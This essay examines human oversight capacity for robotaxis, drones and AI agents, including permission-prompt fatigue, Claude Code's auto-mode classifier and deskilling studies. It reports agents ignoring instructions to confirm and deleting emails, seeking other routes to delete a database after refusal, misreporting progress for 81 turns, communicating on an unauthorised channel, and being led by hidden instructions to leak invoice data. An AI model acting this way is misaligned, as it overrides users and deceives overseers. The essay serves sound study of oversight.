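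KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer. That would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. Its own staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 of them. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire.

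City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law now requires such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The total amount of work may not have been large. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, but if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work. 70 assistants could finish it in 50 minutes if the requests arrived at an even pace.

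According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard when each assistant handles one car's question and knows nothing about the car behind it.

Waymo has since improved its staffing for major incidents, but it also gives its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the human confirmations as a precaution in its early days and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Waymo relaxed this check after running short of staff to carry it out, though the change may well make the streets safer. The 7,000 crossings of dark junctions went without incident, according to KQED, whereas cars that stopped to ask for confirmation caused the jams.

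### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run the *fan-out*. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University worked out a simple way to estimate it in the early 2000s:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person needs to get it ready to work alone again. If a machine works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out, or number of machines one person can oversee, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While she helps one machine, the other nine run by themselves, and by the time she has helped all ten, the first needs help again.

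With Waymo's staffing, the same formula implies that a car would have to go about 21 minutes between requests that needed an answer, if all 3,000 cars were on the road and each request took an assistant 30 seconds.

But the formula assumes that the machines take turns. In practice, two may need help in the same minute and none in the next five. Suppose the machines still average 9 minutes alone and 1 minute of help, but both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory). One person then gets these results:

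| Machines | Share of her time spent helping | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

With ten machines, she is idle for a sixth of the time, but each machine still waits twice as long as the help itself takes. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell add waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

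fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A two-minute wait reduces the fan-out to 9/3 + 1 = 4. With only four machines, each would wait much less than two minutes, so her real capacity lies between four and ten, depending on how much harm a wait does. An agent that pays invoices can wait two minutes without much harm, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction may be holding up an ambulance.

All of this assumes that the machines need help independently of one another. If all ten request help at once, the last waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. A shared pool of staff handles random bursts well, because an assistant in Michigan can answer when Phoenix gets busy, but it copes badly with a power cut, when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time. The average rate of requests, which a company would use to plan staffing for a normal day, does not show this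 risk.

After more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck at the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, similarly wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Crowds may explain that jam better than a shortage of remote staff, but they affect many cars at once, as power cuts do.

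Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, takes the sensible precaution of monitoring how busy its remote staff are. If they are overloaded, it can call in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis works even when there is nobody left to call in, but it means turning away customers, perhaps at the busiest time of the day.

### One operator with several aircraft

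Experiments with military operators suggest that performance falls before people are fully occupied. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the person in the table should oversee at most seven machines, because an eighth would keep her busy 71% of the time.

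Cummings and Mitchell found that including the time drones spend waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them, rather than from queues. Even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions, this kind of delay reduced capacity by 36%. A robotaxi that requests help avoids most of this problem, as long as it recognises when it needs help.

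Moving from one machine to another also takes time. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell found that people who alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits were slower just after each switch, even when they knew it was coming and had time to prepare. The delay was only a fraction of a second, but neither task required people to remember what had happened earlier.

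Interruptions lead to mistakes when people have to keep their place in a longer procedure. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick interrupted people who were carrying out a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people then did the wrong step, and interruptions of just over four seconds tripled it.

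An overseer with ten machines is constantly interrupted. If she needs 20 seconds to recall what a machine was doing before she can spend a minute helping it, the fan-out drops from 10 to 7.75, even if no machine has to wait in a queue. Waymo keeps recall time short by giving its assistants short questions that they can answer without knowing what the car did ten minutes earlier. Questions in office work usually require more context. If an AI agent has spent an hour negotiating with a supplier and asks a clerk whether to accept the new terms, the clerk has to read the correspondence first. A ratio of one person to 43 machines is probably far too optimistic for agents of this kind.

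### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on one of its internal platforms. The table below shows how many staff that many agents would need if people helped them the way they help robotaxis or drones. The last column assumes that agents run day and night and that each post takes 5.4 employees to fill. These are not estimates of Anthropic's actual staffing.

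| Agents per person | Overseers on duty | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,500 | 40,500 |
| 7 | 4,300 | 23,100 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 16,200 |
| 43 (Waymo's ratio) | 700 | 3,800 |

Better agents would bring these numbers down. Ignoring queues, a hundred people on duty would be enough if each agent could work for about five hours between one-minute requests for help. But fan-out measures how much help machines need, which isn't the same as how much oversight they need. An agent may ask for less help because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it doesn't recognise the ones it makes. Both raise the fan-out, and a company that looks only at the number of requests can't tell which has happened.

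An overseer can read what the agents write instead of relying on requests, but there may be too much of it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Even at 20 seconds each, which is little time to understand a message, let alone a file of code, reading them all would take an overseer about 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

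Overseeing agents is harder still when they can communicate with one another. An overseer of ten agents that work separately has ten things to follow, but if any two can communicate, there are also 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. With 1,200 agents, there are 719,400 pairs. Each message might look harmless to someone who has read only that one, just as each stalled robotaxi, viewed alone, seemed to need only a simple answer.

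*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. It also warns that agents could hide messages in innocent-looking text or drift into ways of communicating that people can't follow. More human reviewers would help with saturation, but not with hidden or incomprehensible messages.

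A company could have another AI read everything and pass on the suspicious 1%. That would leave a person 700 items, or just under four hours of reading. But the person would never see what the filter missed, as is also the case with programs that pick out suspicious payments.

Reid and colleagues add that the controls depend on who runs the agents. A company that owns every agent in a system can stop all of them. If the clerk's invoice agent is dealing with a supplier's agent, she can stop only her own, and the supplier may not let her see what its agent is doing.

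### The pressure to remove people

Staffing costs and queues give companies a reason to use fewer overseers, and competition strengthens that reason. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, argue that once AI systems make better strategic decisions than people, a system that doesn't wait for human decisions will act faster than more closely supervised rivals. They give high-frequency trading as an early, limited example, since its algorithms buy and sell without consulting anyone but can take only a narrow range of actions. niplav made much the same prediction about people connected to AI by a brain link.

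The speed advantage of working without human approval grows as machines get faster. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds for each step and needs approval every 20 steps, and each approval takes 5 minutes, including the wait. Twenty steps take 500 seconds, compared with 200 for an agent that needs no approval, so the unsupervised agent is 2.5 times as fast. If both agents become ten times faster but approval still takes 5 minutes, the times are 320 and 20 seconds, and the unsupervised agent is 16 times as fast. Approval then takes up nearly all of the supervised agent's time.

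But companies don't compete only on speed. A bank that loses a customer's savings through an unsupervised transfer may lose more than it gained by being quick, and insurers or regulators can insist on a human check. Tallinn and Ngo also don't think fully autonomous AI is inevitable. They propose AI "delegates" that carry out tasks on request, have no lasting goals beyond those tasks, and are continuously monitored and evaluated by people. However, someone has to do that monitoring, and it is subject to the same competitive pressure.

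John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested another answer in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He expects strong economic incentives to let AI systems run companies, and possibly militaries and governments, even if the systems do what people intend. He proposes a "leash", a limit that the AI enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or dismissing an employee, the AI must get a human's approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK", and the AI might have to teach her the background and quiz her.

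Schulman thinks developers could start on this with existing systems, since users already want an assistant to ask before it spends money or hands over a password. The quiz also addresses the problem of a clerk who approves everything without reading it. But it makes each interaction much longer. If an approval takes 15 minutes instead of one, an overseer can handle ten agents only if each works alone for 135 minutes between approvals.

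He himself calls the idea "deeply flawed". People would push to get rid of it because it slows things down. He thinks the most serious flaw is that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AI from doing work it should be allowed to do. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation won a similar rule, people would lose many of the benefits of AI, and some of the required humans would be there to protect a job rather than to check anything.

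The number of people needed would depend on which decisions count as consequential. If each of 30,000 agents made one such decision a day, and each approval took 15 minutes, the approvals would take 7,500 hours a day, or full-time work for about 940 people. If each agent made one a month, about 30 people could do it. A company that wanted to keep up with its rivals could therefore keep the rule but count fewer decisions as consequential.

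## Coding agents that ask permission before they act

Coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer, already work under something like Schulman's leash. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they answer these requests for much of the working day.

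### What the person sees

When a coding agent proposes a command, the program that runs the agent shows it to the user in a permission prompt and doesn't run it unless she approves. She can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

The surrounding program has to block the agent's actions until the user approves them, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Schulman's leash, which the AI would enforce on itself, could fail in the same way.

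Suppose a developer at the clerk's company asks a coding agent to clean up old branches of the invoice software (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code), fix a failing test and put the new version into use. Over the next hour she answers forty prompts, including these five:

| What the agent asks to do | What she would need to know |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | Very little, if the tests use no real data |
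| Run a script called setup.py | What the script contains |
| Delete 14 branches from the shared server | Whether her colleagues still need them, since she may have meant only the copies on her own machine |
| Search the settings files for access tokens | That the system has just refused the agent access, and that the tokens may belong to another task |
| Install the new version with a safety check switched off | Why the check failed a minute ago |

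The last three resemble incidents from an internal log that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In each incident, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had asked.

She can answer the first prompt at a glance. For the others, she would have to open a file, ask a colleague or scroll back through the session. The prompt rarely helps, since most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do.

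### When the harm lies in earlier steps

A permission prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

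Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth version presented the same facts as the log but summed up the consequence in one statement ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), and people approved 24.2%, though the difference between this and the 32.5% could be due to chance.

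The extra information takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the statement of consequences. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. People with the fullest prompts also refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%, and still let through about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

An error may also occur long before anyone could notice it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to trace where 95 failed runs went wrong. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and a further two thirds of the run usually passed before the failure became visible. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner"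 and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so anyone checking on it then would have seen no sign of the error.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's article on auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click "approve" by reflex. When people stop reading requests after many harmless ones, developers call it approval fatigue.

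Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether a user is reviewing them carefully. If one request in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A user who approves 97% might be refusing every bad request along with a few good ones, or refusing 3% at random and letting nearly all the bad ones through.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. A plan is short, written in ordinary language, and presented before the work starts, which is a good time to catch early errors. But users often reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

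Developers' own accounts support both readings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained that careful review "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to ration attention.

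To tell whether people approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are harmless, researchers need to know how often people refuse requests that are definitely bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

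This is strong evidence that the testers were inattentive, but it may exaggerate how inattentive users are. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt their own code, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with its own product.

People did much better in two experiments where bad requests were common. One was Hossain's experiment with volunteers. In the other, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows the results for people who had to approve every action through an ordinary prompt.

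| Test | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% |

The tests used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A real coding session is probably closer to the first row than to the others.

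Anthropic could learn more by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the sessions of consenting users as they work on their own projects. It could also compare how long people spend on risky and routine permission prompts. If users spend two seconds on both, they aren't giving the risky ones more attention.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how Claude Code users change the way they supervise the agent as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners.

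On a hopeful interpretation, experienced users have learned where to look. A beginner approves each command and seldom has a reason to interrupt, while an expert lets the agent work and stops it when something seems wrong. In the terms used earlier, the expert has moved from in the loop to on the loop. More than two thirds of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

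These patterns may have more mundane explanations. Users who no longer get prompts can only refuse an action by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. People who found the tool frustrating may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that, because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste.

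How well interruptions prevent harm depends on which steps people interrupt. A user who interrupts 9% of steps at random will stop about 9% of the bad ones, but a user who focuses on the riskiest steps will stop a much larger share, and will do so before the damage is done. To measure how well users direct their attention, researchers could follow the same users over time, give them tasks of similar difficulty and record which harmful steps they stopped and which they missed. A higher number of interruptions doesn't show that users are catching more harmful steps, since an expert who often interrupts to correct the agent's style may still miss the command that deletes a database.

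### Amazon's objection to constant approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that having a person approve an agent's actions is "not necessarily the gold standard" companies take it to be. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises his reasoning. In his example, a nurse responds to every alarm on her first day, but after weeks of false alarms she becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. He expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, from doing a good job to an okay job to a poor one.

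He objects to approval at high speed but, as Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* makes clear, doesn't want to abolish human supervision. Other large companies have moved in the same direction. Google Cloud's chief operating officer describes a cyber defence led by AI and "overseen by humans". IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", which is close to Elish's complaint that the nearest operator absorbs the blame.

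Amazon holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that it acted on behalf of a particular employee. The company can use the logs to find out whom to ask after an outage, but they don't prevent one, so Amazon also bans certain destructive actions outright, limits what each agent may do and narrows its permissions further for each task.

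Refusing permission without giving a reason doesn't always stop an agent either. Brandwine describes agents that are supposed to upgrade a database and get stuck on deleting and recreating it. If the system denies permission, the agent looks for another way to delete the database. Amazon got much better results when it told the agent why the action was forbidden. A developer who clicks "refuse" without giving a reason may therefore be asked to approve the same plan a few prompts later, in a form she doesn't recognise.

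*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that people should get fewer prompts. In its simulation of a reviewer who tires, asking her about more actions can make the whole system less safe. Yan's experiment with real people gives less encouraging results. For one group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left only the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that went too far. These people refused 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

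A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information). This simple form of working over the loop did worst, with only about 40% of overreaching actions blocked. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when prompted they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions.

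Eighteen prompts take a couple of minutes, which is probably too short for anyone to tire, so the experiment doesn't refute Brandwine. But it suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. People also approve actions because they look useful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

### Sandboxes

One alternative to asking permission is to limit the damage a mistake can do. A sandbox is an environment where the agent can read and change only certain files and has little or no network access. The developer can let the agent run any command there, because the worst outcome is a ruined copy of her project. Nobody has to watch the agent work, so human fatigue doesn't weaken the safeguard.

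Setting up a sandbox takes human attention. The sandbox protects the company only if someone has configured it correctly, and someone has to grant access to each new thing the agent needs, such as a package from the internet or a test database. The developer's request included putting the new version into use, which an agent can't do from inside a closed sandbox. Many users give up on both prompts and sandboxes. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

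### A second model that approves or blocks

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the developer. Auto mode doesn't review harmless actions, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project, which the developer can undo. The second model checks everything else against a list of more than twenty things to block, including mass deletion, sending data outside the company and skipping safety checks.

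This model sees what the user wrote and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A quick first check decides only whether to flag an action, and errs on the side of flagging. The model then reasons at length about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

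Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked only 0.4%. But the full system also missed more dangerous actions. It let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Because the set was so small, the full system's true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

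In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People hoped a human would supply this kind of judgement, and a careful developer would know what she had meant. Anthropic therefore concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviews every action.

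In a study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed.

By those counts, the testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands. If the testers had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 16, but they caught six. Together, the person and the model would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. The commands that the model missed apparently also looked the most ordinary to people.

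Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

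Outside testers have tried to defeat the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the checker, cutting the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable reviewer. Anthropic commissioned that comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so most of the protection in this test came from the agents themselves.

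Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The change is also commercially attractive, because business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The user becomes the fallback, and Claude Code returns to asking her for permission when the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then she may have gone hours without watching the agent's work, and may have lost some of the skill she needs to judge it.

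### Keeping a person for what can't be undone

Permission prompts are most justified when an action is irreversible. If the agent damages a project file, the developer can restore an earlier version, so she loses little by checking afterwards. But if it deletes a customer database that has no backup or sends the raw invoices to an outsider, checking afterwards can't undo the harm. Such actions are also rare enough for someone to spend ten minutes reviewing each one, though a company still needs a rule for recognising them. Although Anthropic is confident in auto mode, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

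Amazon has also kept people for this purpose. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that in March 2026, after a series of outages, the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level staff. This differs from the kind of review Brandwine argued against three months later, in which someone approves several commands a minute. The senior engineer reads a finished change, knows the system and is expected to reject changes when necessary. If the volume of AI-written code keeps growing, however, senior engineers may end up in the position Brandwine describes.

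People don't always approve what an agent puts in front of them. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into a piece of software) refused malicious code despite pressure from an AI agent. This single case doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse.

Outside coding, companies have mostly kept people involved by keeping the agent's runs short. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, in fields from banking to healthcare. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Many of these agents follow a fixed sequence. One prepares requests for medical insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is necessary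 and identifying risks, in that order. Another investigates software faults but can only write a report, and an engineer decides what to change.

The builders said they limited their agents because reliability was their biggest problem. Short runs help. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, a ten-step run has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and a 200-step run has an 87% chance. A reviewer can also read all ten steps, which gives her a fair chance of noticing the invoice rows in the attachment.

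The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' networks, so it can't show how common short runs are now. As agents improve, companies will have less reason to stop them for review. The teams at Adobe and Nuro that Anthropic cites already review only the finished pull requests, leaving agents to work unattended.

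## How working with AI all day changes the person who oversees it

Leaving irreversible decisions to people makes sense only if they are still good at making them. A clerk who has spent two years working with an invoice agent may have lost some of her skill at spotting forged bills, or be too tired to use it. She may also have adopted the agent's way of ranking suppliers. Researchers have looked for all these changes, but mostly in people who use AI as an aid rather than in people who supervise agents, so much of the evidence is indirect.

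### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

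Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. It was automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from about three months before the change with those from three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If it is real, doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand than before.

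The fall in detection may not be real, or the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

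In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. If the only change had been that doctors got worse at working alone, the aided examinations should have found adenomas at least as often as the old unaided ones. Either the doctors' own searching had become worse even with the AI running, or something about the patients or the schedule had changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and the decline remained, but they had no measure of how rushed the doctors were.

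A Norwegian trial followed doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

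| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, a rise to roughly 31%, or anything in between. The AI also made no clear difference to their performance while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to the tool, and a doctor who ignores a tool has little chance to become dependent on it.

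Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish team measured doctors who worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian team measured doctors who had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. That is more reassuring for a hospital whose system is down for a year than for an overseer, who, like the Polish doctors, continues to work with AI.

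The rest of the medical evidence is thin. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and saw no decline in unaided detection, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal". But doctors also improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about that study, described it as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials.

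In one of those letters, which has the same title as the Polish paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute that the change is bad. They call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. They add that reallocation becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. An overseer always needs those skills, because her job is to catch the AI's mistakes. So I would accept the argument for a doctor with a helpful tool, but not for someone whose job is to check the tool.

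### What a survey can say about fatigue

Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about the strain of using it. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling or a fog, slower decisions and headaches. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and those using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk.

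In the survey that the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth discusses in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, people who did a lot of overseeing reported 12% more mental fatigue. Fortune (2026) reports that workers' own estimates of their productivity were higher with up to three AI tools but fell sharply at four or more. People who handed routine tasks to AI reported less burnout, though Bedard and colleagues didn't find a similar reduction in mental fatigue.

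A survey is a reasonable way to find out how people feel but a poor way to measure what they miss, because a tired clerk who overlooks a forged bill doesn't know she has an error to report. The comparison between heavy and light overseers is also unreliable because nobody randomly assigned people four tools or one, and those with four may have had harder jobs to begin with. A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning staff two or six agents, planting the same errors in everyone's work and counting how many each group catches.

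Hallsworth worries about boredom as well as overload, and notes that a person can suffer from both on the same day. The remedies conflict, since overload calls for less to check and boredom for more to do. He adds that a language model's fluent, careful-sounding explanations can give the impression that a second supervisor is already checking the work. An overseer who believes this has less reason to learn to notice errors herself.

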